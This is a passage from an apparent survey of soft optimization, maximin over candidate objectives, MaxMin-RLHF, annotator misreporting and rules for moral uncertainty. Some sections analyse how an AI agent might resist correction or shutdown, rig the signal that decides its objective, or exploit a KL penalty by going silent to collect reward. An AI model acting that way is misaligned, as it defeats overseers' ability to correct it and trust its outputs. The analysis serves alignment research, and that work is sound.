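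Carey also shows that the result depends heavily on assuming that whatever the proxy omits can only be a loss. If the omitted effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, every quantilizer with q below 1 loses its guarantee, and only plain imitation of the base distribution keeps one. For example, suppose half of people's actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and half have a hidden harm of 1,000. Under imitation, these effects average to zero, but the half that the proxy ranks higher could contain all the harmful actions. Carey thinks this describes fully general, autonomous tasks, where actions have complex effects far in the future. He thinks experiments should determine whether useful narrower tasks satisfy Taylor's assumption.

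#### Many small choices

The limit on probability weakens when a system acts repeatedly. A system that quantilizes each choice separately with q = 1/2 can make a particular sequence of twenty choices about a million times more likely than under the base distribution.

Suppose a trading system buys or sells one share every minute, and its base distribution is a coin toss. Another computer records each trade as a 0 or a 1 and, after a million trades, runs the record as a program. No single trade is more than twice as likely as under the coin toss, yet the system could write any program, including a dangerous AI. Quantilizing whole sequences would prevent this, but the system would then have to rank complete plans instead of single trades.

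Someone also has to choose q. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as a knob that seems to improve performance as the risk rises, until the system fails, possibly without warning. Demski raises the same problem in *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment* and adds that a quantilizer might build a maximizer to do its job. This might not even be an unusual action in a world that already contains very intelligent quantilizers.

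#### Letting the data set the limit

Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, tries to replace the hand-picked setting with a measurement. The system has a learned distribution φ over each policy's value and a base distribution γ of ordinary policies. The designer tests φ on examples it wasn't trained on to get a generalization bound B, an upper limit on the average of −log φ(true value) over ordinary policies. A low B means that φ usually gives the true value a high probability density.

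If the system's policy distribution p never multiplies a policy's probability by more than 1/q, the average error can grow by at most the same factor:

average over p of −log φ(true value) + C ≤ (B + C)/q,

where C is a constant that keeps the errors from being negative. The admissible set contains every utility function that satisfies this inequality, and the system picks the p with the highest worst-case value.

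In this method, the set of candidate objectives depends on how hard the system optimizes. If B + C is 0.5, ordinary behaviour has an error limit of 0.5, while a policy distribution with q = 1 percent has a limit of 50, which may rule out almost no objectives. Optimizing harder therefore admits objectives under which the chosen policies are bad. The best distribution is often a quantilizer, but sometimes it also excludes the policies with the highest estimated value, because those estimates are too noisy.

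If the bound holds, the true utility function is always in the set, so the first case of the guarantee applies. Gillen also argues that uncertainty can be much easier to learn than values, since a rule as simple as "be less sure the further a situation is from the training data" may be enough. However, he tested the idea only on a toy problem with an invented φ, and the test of φ doesn't cover policies that γ never produces. He concedes that the method still limits what the system can do, and that people will be tempted to bypass this limit.

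A commenter on Gillen's post points out that almost every method of restraining an optimizer is the best response to some adversary. A worst-case interpretation is therefore weak evidence for a method, and a designer should ask whether the adversary resembles the errors she expects. Another commenter doubts that a system should search for plans with high evaluations at all. Someone planning a fun weekend wouldn't choose a plan that only tricks her into expecting fun, because she wants fun, not a high rating. Gillen originally argued in the post that any useful agent must do something equivalent to optimizing against an evaluation, but he told this commenter that he had misunderstood the opposing view and would remove the passage.

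### When the trusted behaviour is a prediction

*Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions would come from. Language model developers rely on a KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to one that predicts human text. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that the penalty gives little protection against a strong optimizer, even if the people who produced the text were entirely trustworthy.

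A careful predictor that has never seen people in some situation can't rule out that they would behave strangely there, and it should be especially slow to rule out simple behaviour. The optimizer can exploit this. Cohen and colleagues study an idealized predictor that considers every computable hypothesis. They prove that once any unprecedented event occurs, some policy gets nearly the highest possible reward with only a small KL divergence from the predictor. The bound on the divergence depends on the length of the program needed to describe the reward, the event and one further number. More training data makes the remaining unprecedented events more complicated to describe, but this raises the bound extremely slowly.

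Cohen and colleagues illustrated part of the argument with Mixtral, an openly available language model. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. They capped the agent's total KL divergence from the original model at 10 or 20 for a whole conversation. With a cap of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agent used much of the allowed divergence at the start, and staying silent after that added almost none.

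A divergence of 10 is enough to make a behaviour certain when the original model gives it a probability of one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that a teacher keeps saying nothing to a student in even one in 22,000 real conversations. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the original model's teacher above the silent one in 89 percent of pairs. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, since the high reward for silence was not what made it simple.

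As a remedy, their system keeps the most probable models of the human demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. In the earlier PEPO example, these minimums were 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 0.7. PEPO rescales them to add up to one, whereas this system asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.3.

If the true model of the demonstrator is among those kept, the cautious predictor gives no action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Any policy within a KL divergence b of the predictor is then also within b of the demonstrator and never does anything the demonstrator would never do. Requests for help become rarer over time. But there is no practical way to compute the predictor, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse an ensemble as a substitute where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument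 that it covers all the relevant hypotheses. Without that coverage, its members could again share the same errors.

### Making sure that something objects

Demski describes the consensus algorithm, which also relies on one good hypothesis among many. The system makes a prediction only when its leading hypotheses agree closely. Even if 99 of a hundred hypotheses were corrupt and coordinated with one another, they could make the system predict something false only if the good hypothesis nearly agreed with them. But they could still stop the system from making the good hypothesis's predictions by disagreeing whenever those predictions mattered, which Demski finds concerning.

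Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, go further and build a set that contains an objection to every new kind of event up to some level of complexity. Their set consists of models of the world, not objectives, and each model predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will get. The agent works as follows:

1. It ranks the models by probability and keeps the top ones until they cover a fraction β of its beliefs, such as 95 percent.
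2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case reward over those models.
3. It asks a mentor to act instead if that worst-case reward is zero, or if a random draw from its beliefs suggests that the mentor would do much better.

Suppose E is an event that has never happened, such as a particular catastrophe. For any true model of the world, there is a second model that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence before E can distinguish the two, so the ratio between their probabilities stays fixed until then. If β is high enough, the second model remains in the set, and any action that causes E has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent therefore does something else or calls the mentor.

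The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c·w),

where w is the initial probability of the true model and c is the gloomy model's initial probability divided by w. If both w and c are 0.001, a 99 percent guarantee requires β to be 0.99999999. Letting the mentor act for a while before the agent starts would raise w and make this easier. The designer doesn't have to describe E or even think of it.

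In the long run, the agent also earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. It can earn more than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between rewards of 1 and 1/2, the agent learns to take the larger reward more than half the time.

These theorems assume that the true model is in the original class and that actual rewards always stay above some positive minimum. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent is computable in practice only for very simple classes of models. The agent also treats the reward it observes as correct, so the guarantee doesn't cover harm that has happened before and wrongly receives a high reward. A designer could apply the same idea to objectives by adding, for every new event, a candidate that scores it as a disaster. The system would then avoid beneficial new events, such as a new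 cure, as carefully as harmful ones, and only the mentor could try either.

### A mistaken candidate keeps its veto

Using maximin to limit a system's impact has a similar drawback. The default here is immediate shutdown, which scores zero under every candidate, so if the true objective is in the set, the system is in expectation never worse than no system.

That expectation has to use everything the designer knows. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In the first, a plan scores 10 on one candidate and −6 on another, and in the second the scores are reversed. The plan's average score is 2 on both candidates, so the system approves it. A designer who knows which world she is in can see which candidate the plan will score −6 on.

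A mistaken candidate can also give the system a reason to resist correction. Suppose the set contains the true objective and a mistaken one, and the designers are about to notice the mistake and build a new system without it.

| | True objective | Mistaken candidate | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Help, and allow the correction | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Help, and prevent the correction | 2 | 2 | 2 |

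A maximin agent prevents the correction, and the guarantee doesn't rule this out. The zero point arguably takes the correction into account already, since the designers would also build their new system after a shutdown, so the agent can't push the true objective below what it would have been without the agent. In the table, the true objective still gains 2. If the designers later settle on an objective that was never in the set, the guarantee doesn't apply to it at all.

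A designer could give the system a main goal, with a small weight, in addition to the worst-case value, and have it treat a press of the shutdown button as evidence that the main goal is wrong. But the system might not stop when someone presses the button. If it had already lowered some candidates' scores while pursuing the main goal, it might first try to raise them again, which could be dangerous.

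#### Influencing which candidates remain

If later evidence decides which candidates stay in the set, the system may try to control the evidence. Suppose there are two candidates and three options. The first option scores 5 under candidate 1 and 0 under candidate 2, the second scores 0 and 5, and a compromise scores 3 under both. The system will see a signal that points to the right candidate 75 percent of the time. Following the signal has an expected score of 3.75 whichever candidate is right. A maximin agent therefore prefers it to the compromise, even without prior probabilities.

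Suppose the system can rig the signal so that it always points to candidate 1. If the system judges this plan by both original candidates, the plan scores 5 and 0, so its worst-case value is 0. If it judges plans by whichever candidate remains afterwards, rigging the signal scores 5 and looks better than learning from the unrigged signal. The designer can prevent this by making the system evaluate whole plans against the original set. Gillen's method avoids the problem more simply by keeping its distribution over utility functions fixed while the system runs, but the system then can't learn more about what people want.

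#### The candidate that is hardest to satisfy

Even after the designer has given the candidates a common zero point, one candidate's score may be much harder to raise than the others'. Suppose a system has 100 hours to divide between two tasks. Each hour on the first task raises candidate 1's score by a point, and each hour on the second raises candidate 2's by a hundredth of a point. Under maximin, the system spends about 99 hours on the second task, and both candidates score about 0.99. An even split would give them 50 and 0.5. If candidate 2 is a mistake, the system has spent nearly all its time on it.

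Maximizing the sum of the logarithms of the scores would produce the even split. Multiplying a candidate's scores by a constant only adds a constant to the sum, so this rule divides the time equally however slowly the second candidate's score rises. The system would still spend half its time on the mistaken candidate. It would also still reject any plan that scored no higher than a shutdown under that candidate, because the logarithm falls without limit as a score approaches zero.

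## Can people gain by misreporting what they want?

When the candidate objectives belong to people, those people can choose what to report. Maximin favours whoever has the lowest scores, which makes it attractive as a principle of fairness but also means that a person can gain influence by making her own scores look lower.

### The case for serving the worst-off

The philosopher John Rawls argued in 1971 that social and economic inequalities are unjust unless they benefit the least advantaged. He thought people would agree to this principle if they had to choose the rules of their society without knowing their own place in it. Social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, has a similar egalitarian rule. It is maximin with one candidate objective per person.

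Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply this rule to language models. Developers usually pool everyone's comparisons to train one reward model, which then learns an average of all the groups' preferences, weighted by their shares of the data. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower limit on how badly the resulting language model serves a group. The limit rises as the group's preferences become more unusual and as its share of the data shrinks. Their own method has three steps:

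1. Sort the annotators into a preset number of groups. Each annotator joins the group whose reward model best predicts her choices, each reward model trains on its members' choices, and this repeats until the groups settle.
2. Find the group whose reward model gives the current language model the lowest average score.
3. Train the language model briefly on that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty, and return to step 2.

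In a small test with GPT-2, 80 percent of the simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20 percent wanted short ones. A single reward model produced positive but long-winded reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short.

In a larger test, GPT-4 stood in for annotators with conflicting tastes and judged a 7-billion-parameter model's answers before and after training. For one pair of groups, the model trained with MaxMin-RLHF beat the original 57.5 percent of the time by one group's standards and 60 percent by the other's. Training on a single reward model gave 55 and 45 percent when one group had ten times as many annotators, and 56 and 52 percent when the groups were the same size. The result for equal groups is the fairer comparison, because MaxMin-RLHF also learned from equal groups. With only 50 test prompts, the difference between 52 and 60 percent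 could be due to chance.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, compute a DPO-style loss for each group, without separate reward models. They use multiplicative weights to emphasize the groups with the largest accumulated losses. The prompt identifies the group, so the language model can answer different groups differently. They tested a 2-billion-parameter model on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The method improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gaps between countries. They expect little benefit when the groups have similar amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn.

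Later work has found that these methods can serve small minorities poorly. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that MaxMin-RLHF serves a minority worse as its share of the data falls, because the method has to learn the minority's reward from few examples. Its remedy is to learn traits that the groups share. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the KL penalty can hold a language model close to a starting model that already favours the majority, and uses separate majority and minority reference models instead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some links between such methods and social choice theory still rest on preprints.

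### Two people and a thermostat

These methods assume that people answer honestly. Suppose a system sets an office thermostat to some x between 0 (cool) and 1 (warm). Nadia likes a cool office, so her true utility is −x. Tom likes a warm one, so his is −(1 − x). If both report truthfully, maximin picks x = 1/2, and each gets a utility of −1/2.

Nadia can do better by exaggerating. If she claims −3x, maximin picks the point where 3x = 1 − x, which is 1/4. She could also claim to be 0.5 worse off at every temperature, perhaps because of a constant headache. Maximin then picks the point where x + 0.5 = 1 − x, which is again 1/4. Her true utility rises to −1/4 and Tom's falls to −3/4. Tom can return x to 1/2 by exaggerating just as much, but anyone who stays honest loses.

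Under averaging, lying about the headache has no effect, because adding a constant doesn't change which temperature has the highest average. But the other lie gets Nadia exactly what she wants. With truthful reports, every temperature has the same average, and once she claims −3x, the average is highest at x = 0. Even a claim of −1.01x would be enough.

Rescaling each person's scores to run from 0 to 1, one of the methods discussed earlier, cancels both lies but not a lie about the shape of Nadia's preferences. She could claim that her comfort falls steeply and reaches its worst at x = 0.1, which is a utility of −min(10x, 1). The range of this function is already 1, so rescaling only adds a constant.

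| Rule | Truth (−x) | −3x | −x − 0.5 | −min(10x, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/11 |
| Averaging | any x | 0 | any x | 0 or 1 |
| Maximin after rescaling | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/11 |

If the system can choose the temperature at random, the steep claim no longer helps her. An even chance of 0 or 1 gives both people a rescaled score of 1/2, and Tom's score can reach 1/2 only if the average temperature is at least 1/2.

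However, randomizing and rescaling don't protect maximin in general. *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations* (2022) considers dividing items among people when each person's reported values add up to 1. It proves that every rule that maximizes the lowest utility, random or not, is open to an obvious manipulation, even with three people and four items. *Not obviously manipulable allotment rules* (2023) explains that a lie is obvious if its best possible result is better than honesty's best, or if its worst possible result is better than honesty's worst. A person can therefore recognize such a lie without knowing what anyone else will report.

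Annotators who only choose between pairs of answers have no way to claim a headache that lowers every score equally, because comparisons reveal only differences between scores. They can still exaggerate how strongly they prefer one answer. Someone who prefers an answer by 1 point would normally choose it 73 percent of the time, but she can choose it 95 percent of the time. The reward model then infers a difference of 3 points, which is the same exaggeration as reporting −3x.

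### Can any rule make honesty the best choice?

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a better result by lying, whatever the others report. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that such rules are rare. Suppose voters may rank the options in any order, the rule picks a single winner, and at least three options can win. Then either one particular voter always gets her favourite, or some voter can sometimes gain by lying.

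People can manipulate ordinary training from human feedback too. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that pooling everyone's comparisons implicitly applies the Borda count, in which each voter gives an option one point for every option she ranks below it. Suppose three voters rank A above B above C, and two rank B above A above C. A wins by 8 points to 7. If the two who prefer B falsely rank A last, B wins by 7 points to 6. According to *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021), the French Academy of Sciences, to which Borda belonged, tried his rule and gave it up because of this weakness.

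Egalitarian rules are vulnerable to misreporting even when people can report only which options they like. *Fair mixing* (2017) studies rules for sharing time or probability among options in this setting. Suppose three colleagues share a speaker. Ines likes jazz and folk, Omar likes only folk, and Petra likes only metal. The egalitarian rule plays folk half the time and metal half the time, so each enjoys half the music. If Ines claims to like only jazz, the rule plays each style a third of the time, and she enjoys two-thirds of the music.

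Approval voting, which plays whatever the most people like, is strategyproof. But here it would play only folk, and Petra would never hear anything she likes. Giving each person control for a third of the time is also strategyproof, and everyone enjoys at least a third of the music. But this is wasteful if Ines chooses jazz, because she likes folk just as much and Omar would enjoy it too. *Fair mixing* cites a 2005 proof that no rule can be efficient and strategyproof while guaranteeing each of n people at least a 1/n share. *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (2021) similarly finds that no strategyproof rule can satisfy its maximin condition when groups vote on connected yes-or-no questions.

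Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof. In their example, two labelers score two answers. One labeler cares only about a feature that is stronger in answer b, but she falsely claims to dislike a second feature, which only answer a has.

| | Answer a | Answer b |
|---|---|---|
| Lying labeler, true scores | 1/2 | 3/4 |
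| Lying labeler, reported scores | 0 | 3/4 |
| Honest labeler | 1/2 | 3/8 |

With truthful reports, maximin picks answer a, whose lowest score is 1/2. The lie reduces a's lowest reported score to 0, so maximin picks b, and the liar gets 3/4 instead of 1/2. If the system may randomize between the answers, the liar still gains, with an expected score of about 0.64.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a method based on average welfare can do even worse. A single labeler can claim to care enormously about a feature that nobody values, and in the worst case this reduces average welfare from nearly the maximum to almost zero.

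#### What strategyproofness costs

They also prove that with k labelers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average welfare. The proof for random methods uses labelers who each have a different favourite answer but share a second choice that is almost as good. Picking a labeler at random and giving her favourite answer is strategyproof, but it pleases only one labeler, while the shared second choice would please them all. With ten labelers, average welfare is about a tenth of what it could be. The worst-off labeler's expected welfare falls by the same proportion, so the loss is just as large for a designer who cares about fairness. But the bound is for the worst possible set of preferences, and the loss may be much smaller when people mostly agree.

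Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, give a test for strategyproofness when each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. A method is strategyproof exactly when it in effect offers each person a menu that depends only on other people's reports, then gives her the item she likes best. Maximin fails this test in the thermostat example. Nadia can get any temperature by changing how much headache she reports, so her menu includes x = 0, which she prefers to the 1/2 she gets by reporting honestly.

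One way to prevent people from gaining by misreporting is to hold a separate vote on each decision the system will face and count only which option each person prefers. Exaggeration then has no effect, but the votes also don't show who would suffer most. Wojtowicz and colleagues separately derive maximin as a special case of maximizing total welfare while limiting the harm to any individual.

In some settings, people can't gain by misreporting what they want. *The Alignment Game* (2025) models two parties who repeatedly curate a model's outputs and proves that neither can improve its long-run result by misreporting its preferences.

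These results concern incentives and don't show how often annotators lie. A paid annotator who never uses the model has little reason to lie, but users may have more. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) gives the example of navigation apps, which continually collect feedback on routes. A driver who wants less traffic on her own street could gain by misreporting.

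### Invented groups and extreme members

Strategyproofness applies to a fixed set of people. Someone who can add participants may not need to lie about her own preferences at all.

Suppose the office has 1,000 workers, 400 with Nadia's preferences and 600 with Tom's. Maximin still picks 1/2, because copies of an objective don't change the minimum. But one invented worker with the steep claim from the table moves the temperature to 1/11, even after rescaling. Averaging the rescaled scores picks x = 1, and changing that would take more than 200 invented workers.

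MaxMin-RLHF takes the minimum over groups of annotators, so one fake account has little effect. A coordinated team could do more damage. If the designer has fixed the number of groups at two, a team whose answers are unlike everyone else's might take over one group, forcing two sets of genuine annotators with different preferences to share the other.

Ramesh and colleagues' method could be vulnerable to a group that answers at random. No model can reduce the average DPO loss on coin-toss answers below about 0.69. If every other group's loss is lower than this, the weights keep shifting towards the random group.

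An honest member with extreme preferences can also have a large effect on the outcome. If Nadia's true utility were −99x, maximin would pick x = 0.01. Someone who honestly regards every change from current policy as a loss can block all change. The previous section showed that a mistaken candidate can do the same, but evidence might eventually rule that candidate out. When the objection is sincere, the designer has to decide whether it should count for that much.

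### Comparing the defences

A cap limits how far any report can move the result. If the thermostat accepts no headache claim above 0.2, Nadia can lower x to 0.4 but no further. Conditional value at risk also works as a cap. With a 20 percent tail, a group containing 1 percent of the people gets at most 5 percent of the weight, however badly off it claims to be. The drawback is that a small group may really be that badly off, and the cap limits its weight too.

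Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, tie the cap to a group's size. If a group makes up a fraction w of the population, no lie by its members can raise the probability of their favourite answer above

γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ + γ₂ = 1.

With γ₁ = 0.8, for example, a group with 10 percent of the population can reach at most 28 percent. Kim and colleagues prove that ordinary training from human feedback, without a KL penalty, provides no such limit. If people are split 51 to 49 between two answers, it always gives the majority's favourite, so a tiny change in the reports can reverse the result. Their own method estimates the groups' possible shares from the comparisons, so annotators don't have to declare their groups. But fake accounts would presumably inflate a group's share.

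Median rules remove the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose the thermostat is set to the median of Nadia's reported favourite temperature, Tom's reported favourite and a fixed vote for 1/2. The result is 1/2 for every report in the table. Nadia could change it only by voting for a temperature above 1/2, which would make her worse off. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes that people may rank the options in any order, while here everyone prefers temperatures closer to their own favourite.

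Kleine Buening and colleagues adapt the median to language models. Their method estimates how much each labeler values each feature of an answer and takes the median for each feature. It then picks the policy that does best under the worst medians consistent with the data. They prove that the possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per labeler. With enough labelers and comparisons, average welfare also approaches the optimum.

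The proof assumes that the system can vary every feature independently, which is often unrealistic. For example, shortening an answer usually makes it less complete. A minority's preferences can also have little effect on the median. In the GPT-2 test, 80 percent of annotators cared little about length, so the median value of brevity would be close to zero, and the people who wanted short reviews would lose out again.

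If a system could verify people's needs, it could respond to them without relying on what people say. Rawls measured advantage by what he called primary goods, such as income and opportunities, which other people can check. A designer may be able to confirm a medical condition but not how much someone dislikes a warm room. Test questions with known answers catch careless annotators but not people who lie about their tastes. *Users as Annotators* (2025) argues that contracts and tests are infeasible with anonymous users, and filters and weights their data instead. Other researchers have designed payments that reward honest answers, though Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

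To guard against invented groups, a designer needs to control who may add a candidate objective. She can require proof that each participant is a different person, set a minimum size for groups, and fix the groups before anyone reports. Identity checks exclude fake accounts without excluding real people who hold unusual views. A minimum size is less precise. A 5 percent minimum removes a lone extremist's veto, but it also removes the protection of a genuine minority that makes up 4 percent of the population.

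## Under moral uncertainty, does the strictest theory always win?

Under maximin, an ethical theory with extreme scores can determine the choice even if almost nobody believes it, just as one office worker with extreme preferences could determine the thermostat setting. This changes only if another theory scores the alternatives at least as low, or if someone shifts the first theory's scores upward.

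Here the candidate objectives are ethical theories. Each theory scores every act for choiceworthiness, meaning the strength of the moral reasons for doing it. Each theory's weight is a credence, which is either one person's degree of belief in the theory or, for an AI that serves a whole society, the share of people who support it.

### A theory held at 0.1 percent

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, imagine a small firefighting robot that has time for only one of two rooms in a burning building. Someone has collapsed in the room on the right and will die unless the robot controls the flames. Four people live in the room on the left, and there is a 50 percent chance that they are still inside. A utilitarian theory, which counts expected deaths, favours the left. A deontological theory, which judges acts by rules, requires the robot to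 save a person it finds in immediate danger.

| | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 |

The lowest score is −10,000 for the left room and −1,000 for the right, so maximin sends the robot right. Szabo and colleagues give deontology a credence of 1 percent, but maximin does not use credences, so the robot would also go right if the credence were 0.1 percent or one in a billion.

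Deontology determines the choice because its scores are low. Szabo and colleagues also describe an "optimistic" deontology that gives the left room 1,000 and the right room 2,000. This version still strongly favours the right room, but utilitarianism now gives each room its lowest score, so maximin sends the robot left.

Suppose the original deontology has a strict rival, which forbids abandoning the larger group and gives the left room 0 and the right room −5,000. Whichever room the robot enters, it breaks a strict rule. Maximin picks the lesser violation, the right room at −5,000. If we triple the rival's scores, the right room falls to −15,000 and the robot goes left. Neither theory includes a way to compare its violations with the other's, so it is hard to defend one set of numbers over the other. If both prohibitions are infinitely severe, both rooms score minus infinity and maximin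 doesn't choose between them.

### Fanaticism under averaging

The most popular rule for moral uncertainty is to maximize expected choiceworthiness, which is the average of the theories' scores weighted by credence. With 1 percent credence in deontology, the left room averages −101 and the right room −12. At 0.1 percent, the averages are −11 and −3. The robot goes right in both cases, although nearly all the credence is in a theory that favours the left.

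Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Jacob Ross raised it in 2006, and *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) illustrates it with Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He has 99 percent credence in utilitarianism, under which lying scores 9.99 and not lying scores 0, and 1 percent in an absolutist theory under which no consequences can justify a lie. If the absolutist theory scores lying at minus infinity, the credence-weighted average for lying is also minus infinity, however small his credence in that theory, as long as it is above zero.

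Ross considered either accepting this result or denying that anyone should have more than an infinitesimal credence in such theories. MacAskill and colleagues reject both replies. A credence of zero would mean that no evidence could change Doug's mind, yet he ought to reconsider if all his intellectual peers became absolutists after long reflection. Accepting the result doesn't help, because Doug should also have some credence in a theory under which failing to save the ten people is infinitely wrong. Every real option then has some chance of being infinitely right and some chance of being infinitely wrong, so its average value is undefined.

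Their main answer is that the same difficulty arises with uncertainty about facts, such as a tiny chance of an infinitely good heaven, and that whatever solves one problem will probably solve the other. They also suggest treating absolutist theories as rankings that don't measure how much better one act is than another. This would remove the infinite scores, but including the theories in a weighted average or a minimum would then require further assumptions.

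Maximin and averaging go wrong in different ways. Averaging weighs the gap between two acts under each theory by the credence in that theory. Deontology favours the right room by 9,000 points and utilitarianism favours the left by 1, so averaging sends the robot left once the credence in deontology falls below one in 9,001. Maximin sends it right however low that credence is. But maximin responds only to low scores, whereas averaging can also let a very high score under an unlikely theory decide the choice. For example, averaging still sends the robot right when the credence in the optimistic deontology is 1 percent.

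Szabo and colleagues call a rule fanatical at level k if, for any set of theories and acts, someone could add theories with a total credence of at most k that determine the ranking by themselves. They prove that maximin and averaging are both fanatical at every level, however small. Their definition doesn't distinguish the two rules because the added theories can be as extreme as necessary.

It is also debatable whether fanaticism is always a mistake. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes someone with 60 percent credence that eating meat is fine and 40 percent credence that it is as bad as cannibalism. If she only slightly prefers the taste of meat, it seems right for the less likely view to decide. But another example in the paper is Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects can't suffer. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, more than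 a billion for every person, so even a tiny credence that they can suffer leads her to spend nearly all her time and money on them. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that rejecting such conclusions is worse, because it requires judgements that are either inconsistent between gambles with the same structure or absurdly sensitive to small differences in probability. This argument supports giving some weight to a small probability, whereas maximin ignores probabilities.

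### Seven rules in one burning building

To compare the alternatives, we can let the robot compromise by spending a minute on the fire in the right-hand room before breaking down the door on the left. Suppose this scores −1.2 under utilitarianism and −2,000 under deontology. The table shows what each rule recommends as the credence in deontology rises.

| Rule | 0.001% | 1% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
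| Maximin | Right | Right | Right |
| Minimax regret | Right | Right | Right |
| Averaging | Left | Right | Right |
| Cut-off at 5%, then maximin | Left | Left | Right |
| My Favourite Theory | Left | Left | Left |
| Variance voting | Left | Left | Compromise |
| Nash bargaining | Left, almost certainly | Left, with 95% probability | Compromise |

**Minimax regret** also does not depend on credence. The largest regret is 9,000 for the left room, 1,000 for the compromise and 1 for the right. Regret depends only on the gaps between options, so the optimistic version of deontology would control the choice too. If we rescale both theories to run from 0 to 1, minimax regret picks the compromise at every credence.

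Under **My Favourite Theory**, a person acts on the moral theory in which they have the highest credence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt trace the rule to Edward Gracely (1996), who also objected that averaging makes sense only if the theories share a unit. The rule needs no shared unit, but it ignores the stakes, so under it the person who is 60 percent sure that eating meat is fine should eat it.

Szabo and colleagues' trimmed mean is closely related to the **credence cut-off** described earlier. For each act, it removes the theories that give the lowest scores, up to a total credence of k, does the same for the highest scores, and averages the rest. At k = 10 percent, a theory with 1 percent credence can't dominate the result, but a theory with more than 10 percent still can. Szabo and colleagues also propose picking the act with the highest median score, weighted by credence. They prove that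 this method is never fanatical, but under it any theory with more than half the credence determines the choice by itself. They suggest moderate trimming as a compromise.

**Variance voting** gives the theories equal variance before averaging them. In the table, it picks the compromise when credence in deontology is between 19 and 88 percent.

**The moral parliament**, suggested by Nick Bostrom and others, treats theories as delegations that negotiate and vote, with seats in proportion to credence. In a single majority vote with no bargaining, utilitarianism would win at all three credences in the table. But delegates who expect many decisions can trade votes, conceding on issues they care little about in return for support on issues they care a lot about.

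**Nash bargaining** makes the negotiation precise. It picks the option, or the lottery over options, that maximizes

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × …,

where uᵢ is the score under theory i, dᵢ is the score if the theories fail to agree, and pᵢ is the credence. In the table, disagreement gives each theory its worst available score, −2 for utilitarianism and −10,000 for deontology. At 1 percent credence in deontology, the solution is a lottery with a 95 percent chance of the left room and a 5 percent chance of the compromise. From 20 to 89 percent it is the compromise for certain, almost the same range as for variance voting.

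The result depends on what counts as disagreement. If disagreement meant 1,000 deaths, giving a utilitarian score of −1,000 and leaving deontology's score unchanged, the robot would go right even at 1 percent credence in deontology. By utilitarian standards, both options would be so much better than disagreement that the difference between one death and two would hardly matter. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that Nash bargaining resists fanaticism better than averaging but isn't immune to it, and they find no uniquely compelling way to choose the disagreement point.

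They identify two further problems. One is that Nash bargaining treats lotteries as compromises. Someone torn between giving to the poor and helping animals may want to split her money, but under this rule a suitably weighted coin toss for the whole sum can be just as good. The other is that combining decisions can change the answer. In their example, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate to preventing human extinction or helping the homeless. She gives equal credence to two theories:

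| | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, prevent extinction | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, prevent extinction | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny considers both decisions together, Nash bargaining selects the second row, which follows each theory on the issue that matters more under that theory. If she considers them separately, it selects a coin toss for each, because neither calculation compares the importance of the two decisions under each theory. Averaging avoids this problem when the theories score the two decisions independently. In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively ranked bargaining below averaging over suitably rescaled theories. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call the comparison an open question.

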